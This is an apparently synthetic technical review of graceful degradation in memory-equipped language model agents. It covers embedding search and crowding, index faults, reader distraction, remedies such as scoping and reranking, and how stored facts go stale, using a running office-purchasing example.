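# Graceful degradation in language model agents with memory: how retrieval quality falls and how systems can signal it

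## How agents store and retrieve memories, and what graceful degradation means

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, calling tools such as search engines, databases or order forms. Agents that work for the same person or organisation over weeks or months usually keep a memory, which is a store of past conversations, facts and lessons outside the model. The agent searches this store when a task calls for something from an earlier session. In engineering, graceful degradation means that when part of a system fails, the system still provides a reduced service that people can depend on. The idea matters for agents because their memories tend to get worse with use. The store fills up, some of its contents go out of date, and repeated summarising loses detail, often while the agent's answers remain as fluent as before.

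### Why agents need memory outside the model

Without an external store, a language model can hold information only in its weights and its context window. The weights, the numerical parameters set by training, hold general knowledge. The context window holds the text the model can read at one time, such as its instructions, the current conversation, and the output of its tools. Neither is well suited to keeping a running record of a client's decisions. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that a fact in the weights is hard to audit or delete, and that adding a new one requires further training. The context window has a size limit and starts empty at the next session. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

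Context windows have grown, which weakens part of this case. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the release version of GPT-4 had room for about 140 short messages. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong model with the full history in its window answered nearly all the direct questions in the paper's benchmark, AgingBench. The benchmark's main test histories run to about 122,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). But longer contexts cost more money, because the computation in a standard model grows with the square of the text's length. Models in AgingBench also did badly on harder questions, such as how many times a value had changed, even with the full history in view. Du cites a result from MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, in which replacing an active memory with a long context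 alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

### One fact in four stages

Zhu and colleagues divide an agent's use of memory into four stages: write, store, retrieve and use. Suppose an agent places orders for an office. In January the office manager tells it that the budget limit for the year is 40,000 euros, and in June she cuts the limit to 25,000.

In the writing step, the system saves information from the January conversation. It can store the raw record, which is the manager's message word for word, or a derived entry that a model composes from the message, such as "Office budget limit: 40,000 euros". The derived entry is shorter and easier to search, but the model has to choose what to leave out before anyone has asked a question. Zhu and colleagues call this constraint the write-before-query barrier. If the manager added that the limit excludes rent, the one-line entry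 omits that exception.

The entry then goes into the memory store, ideally with its date and a link back to the message. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes how Mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework, handles new facts. A model compares each one with the five most similar stored facts and decides whether to add it, update an old fact, delete one or do nothing. For the June message, an update leaves a single entry of 25,000 euros, while an addition leaves two entries, each worded as though it were the current limit.

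Retrieval begins when the agent needs the fact. Suppose that in September, before anything has been spent, a colleague asks for twelve standing desks at 2,600 euros each, or 31,200 euros in total. The colleague doesn't mention a budget, so the assistant has to infer that a limit might apply and write a query for it. Zhu and colleagues found that indirect requests like this lowered accuracy across the memory systems they tested, compared with questions that explicitly named the fact.

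In the last stage, a model called the reader receives the retrieved items and acts on them. If it receives only the 40,000 limit, it places the order, and if it receives only the 25,000 limit, it refuses. If it receives both, it has to work out which one applies, and it can get this wrong even if the search was perfect.

Since the same wrong order can start at any of these stages, Zhu and colleagues look for the fault by replacing parts of the system. They first measure the accuracy of the unmodified agent. They then replace its search with an ideal one that always returns the relevant stored items, and finally they bypass the store and give the reader the original passages. If accuracy in the three conditions were 50%, 70% and 90% (invented figures), retrieval would account for 20 points of error, writing for another 20, and the reader for the remaining 10, since it had the evidence and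 still answered wrongly. The method identifies a likely stage to repair, but Zhu and colleagues do not claim that it gives an exact causal breakdown.

### How a search finds an entry

Most memory stores search by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a separate model computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes one for every entry in advance and one for each query as it arrives, then compares them by cosine similarity:

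cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

In this formula, q is the query's list of numbers and d is the entry's. The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by both vector lengths, so the score depends only on direction. Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0. In two dimensions, a query at (3, 4) scores 24/25 = 0.96 against an entry at (4, 3) and 15/25 = 0.60 against an entry at (5, 0).

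The score measures only resemblance. "The budget limit is 40,000 euros" and "The budget limit is 25,000 euros" differ in one figure, so their embeddings will normally be close together, and the score doesn't show which sentence is still true.

Keyword search matches the words in the query against the words in each entry. The usual formula, BM25, scores an entry by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Keyword search is good at finding exact strings such as order numbers, which embeddings can fail to tell apart, but it misses an entry about a "spending cap" when the query is "budget limit". Many systems therefore combine keyword and embedding search, and add filters on date or topic.

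Whatever the scoring method, the system ranks the entries and passes the best k to the reader. This is called top-k retrieval, and in the Mem0 pipeline k is five. No language model is involved in this step, so nothing checks whether the five items answer the question, and the search returns five even when the store holds nothing relevant. The right entry can also rank just below the cutoff. When Packer and colleagues ran embedding search over Wikipedia for a sample of 50 questions, the document with the answer often ranked outside the first dozen.

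Two standard measures of search quality are precision at k, the share of the k returned items that are relevant, and recall at k, the share of the store's relevant items that the search returned. If a search returns five items, two of them relevant, and the store holds three relevant items, then precision is 2/5 = 0.40 and recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. Precision at five could not have exceeded 0.60 here because the store holds only three relevant items, so low precision doesn't prove that a search was bad. Raising k can increase recall and never reduces it, but it usually lowers precision and gives the reader more material to mistake for the answer.

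Both measures count every relevant item equally, which is a serious limitation for an agent that acts. Suppose the three relevant items for the desk order are the January limit, the June cut and a note that furniture counts towards the budget. A search that misses the furniture note has the same recall, 0.67, as one that misses the June cut, but only missing the June cut is likely to lead the agent to spend 31,200 euros against a limit of 25,000. Du adds that retrieval scores also don't show whether the agent used the right document correctly.

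*MemFail* (2026), a stress test of memory systems, includes a search that returned entries on the right topic but without the detail needed to answer the question. The store held enough to establish that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returned an entry saying that she writes them "only during certain visits to places", along with one about her postcard collection. When asked whether she would write to the teacher from a distant coastal resort, the model answered "maybe", but the correct answer was "no".

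### Tiered memory and the designs that followed

Tiered memory gives an agent a small working context that is always in view and one or more larger stores that it has to search. The assistant needs the budget limit for almost every order, so the limit belongs in the working context, while a chat about the colour of the desks can stay in an archive. The design comes from MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues modelled on virtual memory. In virtual memory, an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk so that programs appear to have more fast memory than the machine has.

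In MemGPT, the text visible to the model, called the main context, has three sections: fixed instructions, a small block of working notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a running summary of older ones. MemGPT also has two stores outside the main context. Recall storage is a database of every past message, and archival storage holds documents and longer notes. The model moves text between these tiers by calling functions. When the context window is, for example, 70% full, the system inserts a warning so that the model can save important information. When the window is full, the system removes a batch of messages, perhaps half the window's worth, and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The original messages stay in recall storage indefinitely. If the model had copied a budget limit into its working notes, the limit would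 remain visible after this removal. If the limit had been only in the removed messages, the model would have to search recall storage for it unless the new summary included it.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier sessions of long chats. GPT-4 alone answered 32.1% correctly, and GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5% correctly. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of MemGPT's design, because much of the gain probably comes from being able to search the full conversation, while the plain model saw a lossy summary of the past sessions. The experimenters also told the MemGPT agent to reply with a best guess and the plain model to reply "NO ANSWER" if it lacked the information, and they graded an admission of not remembering as wrong. The test therefore rewarded guessing, which suits a recall benchmark but would be a poor habit in a purchasing assistant.

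*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that MemGPT later became the Letta platform. Other systems have kept its tiers. MemoryOS, for example, sorts conversations into short-, mid- and long-term storage. Current designs differ more in what they store. The simplest store and search raw passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. This keeps the manager's January and June messages intact and leaves the reader to reconcile them. Mem0 stores extracted facts, which are short statements that a model updates or deletes as new ones arrive.

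In a third group of systems, the agent writes and maintains its own notes. In *SelfMem* (2026), the agent starts with an empty workspace, records a reason for each thing it writes, and can check its notes for stale values, contradictions or missing support in the source before revising them. A-Mem, which *ThinkFlow* (2026) traces to the Zettelkasten method of linked index cards, stores small notes with keywords and tags, and a model connects each new note to its neighbours. Full graph memories store entities and the relations between them, so the office could have a dated link to each of its two limits. This structure helps answer questions that similarity search handles badly, such as what changed last week, but someone has to design the schema first. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) also covers memories inside the model's weights and activations, which are harder to inspect.

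Zhu and colleagues compared ten systems on four kinds of loss, and none did best on all four. Systems that keep everything lost few facts but tended to answer with outdated ones, while systems that rewrite their memory to fit a size limit lost facts that had never changed. The paper is a preprint and its histories are synthetic, so its ranking of particular products deserves less weight than this trade-off.

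### What graceful degradation asks of a memory

Engineers of dependable systems assume that parts will fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. It describes a system as being in a degraded mode when some of its functions have failed but it still offers a subset of the services its users need. Such modes range from slightly slower service to emergency operation and safe shutdown. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how a car computer with a failed processor can stop its less important programs to keep the important ones running. It notes that a system needs information about its own state to make this choice while running.

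*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) treats degradation as a temporary weakening of what the system must achieve, and recovery as restoring the original requirement. This approach carries over well to software agents. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle following a pipeline must find the pipe again within 5 seconds of losing sight of it in clear water, but the limit rises to 15 seconds in murky water so that the vehicle can descend more slowly and safely. The design needs a component that detects changes in conditions, another that computes the strongest requirement the vehicle can still meet, and a planner that selects actions to meet it.

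For an agent with memory, graceful degradation means that retrieval quality falls gradually, and the system detects the fall and reduces what it attempts accordingly. For example, a purchasing assistant that approves or refuses orders by itself when its memory is reliable could, when its memory is doubtful, quote the last spending limit on record, give the date, and ask the manager to confirm before it spends anything. There can be many steps between full service and none. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) recommends treating degraded service as a continuum that depends on the application, because the amount of decline that is tolerable varies between uses.

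Graceful degradation requires detecting the decline as well as keeping it gradual. Accuracy averaged over a thousand questions can fall gradually from 90% to 70%, but each person who asks a question gets one answer that is either right or wrong, just as the desk order is either appropriate or not. In one respect, a slow decline may even be worse than a crash, because people are less likely to notice it.

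In a silent failure, the system has no such detection or ignores it, so its answers stay fluent but become wrong. Writers on agents use "silent" to mean that service is lost without a warning. Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Du observes that tiered memories are prone to unsignaled failures. When such a system moves the wrong record out of view, its reply is somewhat worse, but there is no error message or log entry.

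In one AgingBench experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a RAG system that kept the complete raw history, using facts that never changed. Its accuracy still fell as similar entries accumulated around the right ones. The reader model rarely declined to answer, and increasingly it gave a value that belonged to someone else. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern only indicative, because the prompt asked for a bare value, which discourages a model from saying that it does not know. However, they saw something similar when they asked for finished work such as a draft email. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

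Falling retrieval quality is hard to detect partly because a top-k search over a declining memory still returns its five items promptly, all of them on topic. A failed sensor in a vehicle, by contrast, often stops sending data or sends readings outside the possible range, and a simple monitor can catch either. A detector for memory has to judge the content of the results instead. Avižienis and colleagues note that detectors can miss a real loss or raise a false alarm. A purchasing assistant that asks the manager to confirm every box of pencils raises false alarms, and she will soon stop reading its questions.

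## How search gets worse as the store grows and fills with noise

A memory entry can stop appearing in search results even while it remains in the store, unchanged and true. The reader receives only the top k entries, and each entry the agent adds might rank above the target, the entry that answers the query.

### A simple model of crowding

Suppose that a search returns ten items, and that each unrelated entry has a probability of 0.001 of outranking the target. The search returns the target as long as no more than nine entries outrank it. With N unrelated entries, the average number that do so is λ = 0.001 × N. Because many entries each have a small chance, the Poisson distribution closely approximates how the actual number varies:

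P(target returned) ≈ e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

| Entries in the store | Average number outranking the target | Chance that the search returns the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | over 99.99% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

A store that worked well at 5,000 entries is useless for this query at 20,000, though the target hasn't changed. Returning more items postpones the problem. At 20,000 entries, a search finds the target 47% of the time if it returns twenty items and 98% of the time if it returns thirty. But the number of items returned has to grow about as fast as the store, and the reader has to cope with the extra text.

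In the model, every entry has the same chance of outranking the target, independently of the others. Neither assumption holds in real stores. Competitors come in groups, so if one confirmation of a desk order outranks the budget limit, the other forty probably do too. The chance of an entry outranking the target also varies between queries. Suppose it is 0.0001 for half of them and 0.002 for the other half. At 10,000 entries, the search succeeds on nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, for an average of about 50%, and the average is about the same at 20,000. Average success can therefore fall slowly, or even level off, while some queries go from almost always succeeding to almost always failing.

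Similar entries do more damage than unrelated ones, and *The Interference Gap* (2026) models this with a rule from the psychology of memory called the fan effect. If f entries share the cue that the query uses, then

d′(f) = d′₀ − (α/σ) ln f

Here d′ measures how far the target's typical score stands above a competitor's, in standard deviations, and d′₀ is its value when no other entry shares the cue. The ratio α/σ determines how fast d′ falls as more entries share the cue. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% accuracy and a d′ of 1 to about 69%. If α/σ were 0.5 (an invented value), seven entries about the same supplier would lower d′ from 2 to about 1. Because of the logarithm, the first few competing entries lower d′ the most.

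### Two measurements of the decline

Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, tested crowding after they noticed it in a chatbot at the Wyoming Department of Transportation. They used 32 queries and 16 "gold" documents that people had labelled as containing the answers. They kept the gold documents in the index throughout and added randomly chosen documents from the agency, with five different draws at each intermediate index size. The queries, the embedding model and the number of returned passages (ten) stayed the same. The search compared each query with every passage, so shortcuts in the index could not have caused the losses in retrieval quality.

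| Documents | Passages (approx.) | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (gold only) | 10,000 | 0.831 | 1.000 |
| 54 | 20,000 | 0.759 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 44,000 | 0.672 | 0.938 |
| 200 | 57,000 | 0.559 | 0.931 |
| 400 | 86,000 | 0.472 | 0.906 |
| 700 | 136,000 | 0.358 | 0.838 |
| 1,128 | 218,000 | 0.281 | 0.750 |

As the store grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, precision fell by 63% and recall by 23%. At full size, seven of the ten passages given to the reader typically came from the wrong documents, and the search missed a quarter of the documents that contained the answer. The recall figure may overstate how well the search worked, because any passage from one of those documents counted as relevant, whether or not the passage itself contained the answer.

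Recall fell from 0.975 with 20,000 passages to 0.750 with eleven times as many, whereas the simple model would have predicted a fall to practically zero. Recall stayed this high partly because a gold document held about 600 passages on average, any of which could represent it in the results. An agent's memory often has only one short entry for a fact, so the search has to find that particular entry.

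A second experiment found a milder decline over a larger range. In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) ran 200 web-search queries against collections of 1,000 to 1,000,000 passages, again with exact search. Their nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results, fell from 0.990 at 1,000 passages to 0.910 at 100,000 and 0.736 at a million. Recall at 10 was still 0.868 at the largest size, higher than the Wyoming system's recall with about a fifth as many passages.

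The distractors probably explain the difference. Zerhoudi and colleagues filled their collections with passages sampled at random from the web, most of which have nothing to do with any given query. The Wyoming documents all come from one agency and share its vocabulary, and some are successive editions of the same manual. The Wyoming test suite also deliberately included queries that the production system had already failed on. The strength of the embedding model doesn't explain the difference, because Zerhoudi and colleagues used a small model with 384 numbers per passage, while Subedi and colleagues used a larger one with 1,024. An agent's memory is more like the Wyoming collection because its entries concern the same few people, projects and suppliers, so its designers should expect the steeper decline.

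Some categories also lose more than others. Subedi and colleagues measured the share of results that came from outside the query's category. It was 53% for the design manual, which has 1,405 passages, but only 10% for the construction manual, which has 6,641. Across seven state transport agencies, smaller categories generally lost more. The purchasing assistant's store has only a few entries about the budget among thousands of order confirmations, so budget entries are the kind that get crowded out of the results first.

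*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) finds that, for agents that write their own experiences back into memory, how alike the stored entries are does not predict collapse. Measuring density is therefore a poor way for operators to anticipate trouble across the whole store, though crowding by similar entries can still cause a particular search to miss.

### Faults in the index

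Comparing a query with every entry becomes slow in very large stores, so most vector databases use an approximate index. The best known is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each vector to a limited number of neighbours. A search enters the graph at a fixed point and follows the links towards the query, keeping a list of the best candidates found so far. The longer that list is allowed to be, the more of the graph the search covers before it stops.

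Engineers measure such an index by a different kind of recall, the share of the true nearest vectors that the approximate search returns. An index can score 100% on this measure and still return ten useless entries if those ten are the nearest. Crowding is a fault in the ranking itself, whereas an index fault is a failure to carry out the ranking correctly.

Faghfoor Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026), in *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, confirmed that when the settings stay fixed, index recall falls as the data grow. More vectors lie close to the query and compete with the true neighbours for places on the candidate list. A longer list restores recall but takes more work per query. On all eight of their datasets, the work per query at a fixed recall initially grew as N^c, with c between 0 and 1, which is much faster than the logarithmic growth commonly described in database documentation.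 If c were 0.5, a store a hundred times larger would take ten times the work. If the operator never lengthens the list, recall falls without any error message. The usual precaution is to run an exact search for a sample of queries from time to time and compare the results.

For most agents, approximate search reduces retrieval quality much less than crowding does. In the million-passage test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, an HNSW index with default settings lowered nDCG@10 by 0.017, from 0.736 to 0.719, while growth from 1,000 passages had already lowered it by 0.254. *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) reports average losses of at most 0.015 on collections of up to 15 million documents, with a generous candidate list of 1,000. It also reports negligible speed differences between exact and HNSW search below 100,000 documents. An agent with tens of thousands of entries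 can therefore use exact search and avoid the faults of approximate indexes.

Deleting and inserting entries can also damage the graph. When HNSW reuses the slot of a deleted vector, it rewires the links around it, and a vector whose only incoming link came from the deleted one may end up with none. That vector stays in the database, but no search can reach it. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) deleted and reinserted a random 5% of a standard image dataset about 3,000 times. By the end, 3–4% of the vectors were unreachable and recall had dropped by about 3%. A longer candidate list didn't help because no path led to the unreachable vectors. The test was severe, replacing the average vector 150 times, but memory systems that constantly update their entries push an index in the same direction.

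The third fault appears when someone changes the embedding model. Each model represents meaning differently, so comparing one model's list of numbers with another's tells you nothing about how similar the texts are. If the lists have different lengths, the comparison fails with a visible error. But OpenAI's ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small both produce lists of 1,536 numbers, so a store that mixes them will return meaningless scores that look normal. *HAKES* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a vector database that rebuilds its index whenever the embedding model changes. The system must first compute new embeddings for all the stored text, so it needs to have kept that text. On the laptop that Zerhoudi and colleagues used, this step took about three minutes for 100,000 passages and 48 minutes for a million.

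| Fault | Does a longer candidate list repair it? | Does rebuilding the index repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other entries outscore the target | No, though returning more items may | No |
| Approximate search misses near entries as the store grows | Yes, with more work per query | Partly, if the new graph has more links |
| Repeated updates leave entries unreachable | No | Yes |
| Queries and entries come from different embedding models | No | Only after re-embedding every entry |

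### What a single vector cannot represent

Even a perfect index can return only those sets of entries that the embeddings allow. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions (numbers per embedding) a system needs if some query is to retrieve every possible set of k entries out of n. They required each wanted entry to outscore each unwanted one by at least 2γ, and proved that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

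d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n. The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own query vector, the query vectors for any two sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many points at that spacing.

With γ at 0.1, returning any ten of 10,000 entries takes at least 33 dimensions, which every modern embedding model has. Returning any thousand out of a million takes at least 3,296, more than most systems use. The true requirement is higher than the bound. Weller and colleagues tested this by optimising the vectors directly, without using any text. To return every pair among 100 entries, they needed more than 18 dimensions, while the bound gives 4. Extrapolating from such runs, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions are enough to return every pair among at most about 4 million entries.

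Few agents have stores that large. A greater concern for most agents is how embedding models perform on LIMIT, a dataset that Weller and colleagues built from sentences such as "Jon likes apples" and questions about who likes what. Leading models did badly on it despite the simple wording. LIMIT tests combinations of only a small number of documents, well within what the extrapolation allows, so the failures probably come more from how models learn from text than from geometry. An agent should distrust embedding search for questions that join otherwise unrelated entries, such as "Which orders did Marta approve, or cost more than 5,000 euros?" Searching more of the index or rebuilding it doesn't help. Weller and colleagues suggest more expressive methods, such as models that read the query and the entry together or that keep several vectors for each text.

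The limit applies to sets of entries, so a search can still reach any individual fact. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes "hidden" documents that can never be the nearest neighbour of any query, but with cosine similarity, a query identical to the entry gets the highest possible score, 1. A poorly worded query may miss the entry, but a better one can find it.

### What the reader does with the extra items

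Finding the target is only half of the task. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, separate the two halves by writing the chance of a correct answer as a product:

P(correct) = P(target retrieved) × P(correct, given that the target was retrieved)

The formula counts any answer given without the target as wrong. If the search returns the target 75% of the time and the reader then answers correctly 80% of the time (the second figure is invented), overall accuracy is 60%. Irrelevant items can lower the reader's accuracy even when the search returns the target just as often.

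Context length alone can lower performance. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) kept the evidence and the difficulty of the questions constant while adding irrelevant text, and performance tended to fall as the text grew. It cites a 2025 finding that this can happen even when retrieval is perfect. In a larger comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. The rate rose from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B. An agent whose search has missed its target is in a similar position, since it has plenty of text that doesn't contain the answer.

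The losses of more than 25 points in that comparison came from Llama models released in 2024, and newer models do better on simple lookups. *SCOUT* (2026) describes leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 as nearly perfect at finding one planted sentence in a long text. It also cites benchmarks in which accuracy still drops when the evidence is implied or scattered across a document.

Two experiments with 2026 models suggest that the kind of extra item matters more than the number. *MINTEval* (2026), a benchmark of memory under interference, varied the number of retrieved items given to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Performance rose sharply between one item and five, then mostly levelled off. With the better of two embedding models it peaked at around fifty items, so the added noise did this model little harm on average. Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v4-pro on travel-planning tasks in which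 the traveller's preferences change. Harmless extra memories had a small, irregular effect, but repeated copies of old history, or another value for the same preference, made the agent much less likely to follow a valid update. Like outdated versions of a fact, these memories competed with the update. Sometimes they pushed it out of the results, and sometimes the agent received both and followed the wrong one.

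Earlier research supports this. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) reports from previous controlled studies that irrelevant text distracts a model most when it closely resembles the target. Crowding tends to produce this kind of distraction, because entries displace a target by scoring as similar to the query. A test that pads the context with random paragraphs will therefore understate the harm. However, the mechanism study by Ding and colleagues used only 50 base scenarios, and neither experiment used the strongest models available in late 2026.

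### Remedies and when they fail

The most direct remedy for crowding is to search only the relevant part of the store. If the assistant labels its entries by domain, it can search only the finance entries for a question about spending and skip the thousands of order confirmations. When Subedi and colleagues let a language model choose one domain for each query, precision at 10 in the Wyoming system rose from 0.77 to 0.85, but recall fell from 0.93 to 0.86 and the share of correct answers didn't improve significantly.

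If a filter sends a query to the wrong domain, even the best search can't find the answer. The model picked the right domain only 33% of the time on a collection that Subedi and colleagues assembled from nine sources, where the queries didn't include their source. Correct answers fell from 78.2% to 56.4%. The request for twelve standing desks would be easy to misroute because it looks like a furniture question, while the budget limit that should stop the order is under finance.

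Soft scoping compares the query with the average embedding of each domain, searches the closest few domains and the whole store, and merges the results. If it picks the wrong domains, the merged list still includes results from the whole store. Soft scoping didn't significantly lower the share of correct answers on any collection tested, and on the nine-source collection it raised that share to 82.7%. Faithfulness on that collection, meaning the share of answers whose every claim had support in the retrieved text, fell from 0.77 to 0.69. The size of that drop is uncertain because the faithfulness ratings came from a language model and agreed only weakly with a human rater's on individual answers.

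Hybrid search combines keyword and embedding search because each finds entries that the other misses. A common way to merge the two lists, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each item 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in and adds the results. This favors items that appear on both lists, sometimes too much. An item that comes first in the embedding list but is missing from the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.016. An item in fiftieth place on both lists scores 2/110, or 0.018, so it ranks higher.

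Hybrid search therefore helps on some collections and hurts on others. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that it raised nDCG@10 on medical abstracts from 0.784 to 0.803, because exact matching works well for drug names and clinical codes. On financial passages it lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.512, and in their web-passage test it was worse than embeddings alone at every size. It also doesn't eliminate crowding, since the Wyoming chatbot was already using hybrid search when Subedi and colleagues noticed the problem. Ding and colleagues found that repeated wording particularly misleads keyword search, while related memories crowd out the target in embedding search. They trained a small selector to set the balance between the two methods for each query, using observable signals such as the gap between the top scores and the number of near-duplicates. The selector ranked targets better, but they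 trained and tested it separately on each dataset, so a new store would need its own training examples.

Reranking adds a second, more careful step. A fast first search retrieves perhaps thirty candidates, and then a model that reads the query and each candidate together chooses the best ten. Subedi and colleagues found that this raised correct answers by about 3 to 4 points on several public collections. It slightly reduced them on the Wyoming documents, because the reranker favored passages that were on the right topic but from the wrong year or edition. A reranker that scores only relevance has no basis for ranking June's budget limit above January's. It also can't recover a target that ranked below thirtieth in the first search, so the first search has to be wide.

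Returning fewer items distracts the reader less, but it works only if the target is already near the top. In *MINTEval*, going from five items to one lost most of the benefit of retrieval. Returning more items (a larger k) offsets some crowding but is inefficient. On another store of the Wyoming documents, Subedi and colleagues raised k from 3 to 15 for the 32 labelled queries, and recall rose only from 0.156 to 0.219. With a domain filter, the same increase in k raised recall from 0.156 to 0.312.

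Letting an agent search repeatedly and decide when to stop can improve precision but make its answers less faithful. Subedi and colleagues gave one agent a separate search tool for each domain and up to five rounds of searching. In the Wyoming production system, its precision rose from 0.77 to 0.86, but its faithfulness fell from 0.61 to 0.35. A human rater who didn't know which system had written each answer also found the agent less faithful, though by a smaller margin. In a later test on the nine-source collection, putting all the evidence into a single final call didn't restore faithfulness. Subedi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the model makes unsupported claims when it combines material from several sources, even when more of the retrieved passages come from the right domain.

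## How stored facts go out of date

A memory can also fail by going stale, which happens when the world changes and an entry that was true when the agent wrote it no longer is. For example, an entry giving the office's budget limit as 40,000 euros became stale when the limit was cut to 25,000 in June. Going stale does not in itself lower an entry's rank in similarity search.

### Age and change

An entry's age does not always indicate whether it is still accurate. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, gives the example of a search through a melanoma patient's records in March 2025. The records include a genetic mutation found in 2021, which is still relevant, and a 2023 scan result that no longer holds because the disease has progressed. A system that trusts newer entries more would rank the outdated scan above the mutation.

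It is more useful to know how often facts of a given kind change. In the simplest model, each fact changes at a constant rate of r times a month. In any short period, the same fraction of the surviving facts changes, so the chance that a fact still holds after t months is

P(t) = e^(−rt)

The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of fact | Changes per month | Still true after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | Half-life |
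|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 0.5 | 61% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.4 months |
| Budget limit | 0.05 | 95% | 74% | 55% | 14 months |
| Office address | 0.005 | 99.5% | 97% | 94% | 11.6 years |

Three entries written on the same day can therefore have very different chances of being right a year later. The time t should run from the last confirmation, which may come long after the agent wrote the entry. If the manager mentions in May that the limit is still 40,000, t resets to zero. Karhade's method likewise counts a repeated value as a confirmation and only a meaningfully different value as a change.

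The constant rate is a simplification. Karhade tested it on the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and on 1,163 simulated patient records. In almost every group of facts, the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change, but chemotherapy drugs became more likely to change with time. A Weibull curve, P(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^κ), can describe both patterns. The rate of change falls with age when κ is below 1, is constant when κ is 1, and rises when κ is above 1. If a fact has a 55% chance of surviving its first year, its chance of surviving four years is 9% with a constant rate, but 30% with a κ of 0.5 (an invented value). A falling rate can also appear when a group mixes fast-changing and slow-changing facts, because the fast ones drop out first.

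### Forgetting curves

Many memory systems reduce the weight of an entry as it ages, often with a curve borrowed from research on human forgetting. *Springdrift* (2026), a design for long-running agents, multiplies each fact's confidence by 2^(−age/30), with the age in days, so a fact keeps 0.02% of its original confidence after a year. Under the constant-rate model, the budget limit has a 55% chance of still being true after a year, and the office address has a 94% chance. A half-life of 30 days would suit facts that change about 0.7 times a month, faster than any in the table.

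Setting a separate rate for each category is better in principle, but the rates still have to match how often the facts change. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives facts about a person's identity a half-life of 19 days, so they keep 0.2% of their weight after six months. Financial facts have a half-life of five days. At that rate, the January budget limit would have lost 98% of its weight within a month, although it stayed in force until June.

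The weights in a forgetting curve can reasonably predict which trivia a user is likely to need, since few people ask about last year's chat on desk colours. They are less suited to facts like the office's tax number, which the assistant rarely needs but whose age is irrelevant when it does. Karhade reports that applying one decay curve to all facts performed 18 times worse than ignoring time, and that separate learned rates recovered the loss. The factor of 18 comes from encyclopedia articles and simulated patients, so it may not carry over to agents. Springdrift limits the damage by applying its discount only when it reads an entry, which leaves the stored confidence unchanged.

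Recency is much more useful for choosing between two versions of the same fact. If a search returns both budget limits, the later one is usually right. But the system has to recognise them as versions of one fact, and the reader has to use the right one.

### What happens when old versions stay in the results

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) collected 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that records when each value was valid. Murshed turned them into short statements, fed them to memory systems in date order and asked for the current value. On the 468 test facts, plain embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search 59%.

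The fix that takes the least work is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. With this change, the current version of a fact came first in 92.5% of searches, up from 46.4%. But Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that read the top five results, was less accurate than before. The table gives its accuracy.

| What the memory does | Current version ranked first | Reader's accuracy, no dates shown | Reader's accuracy, dates shown |
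|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every version, ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keeps every version, puts the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
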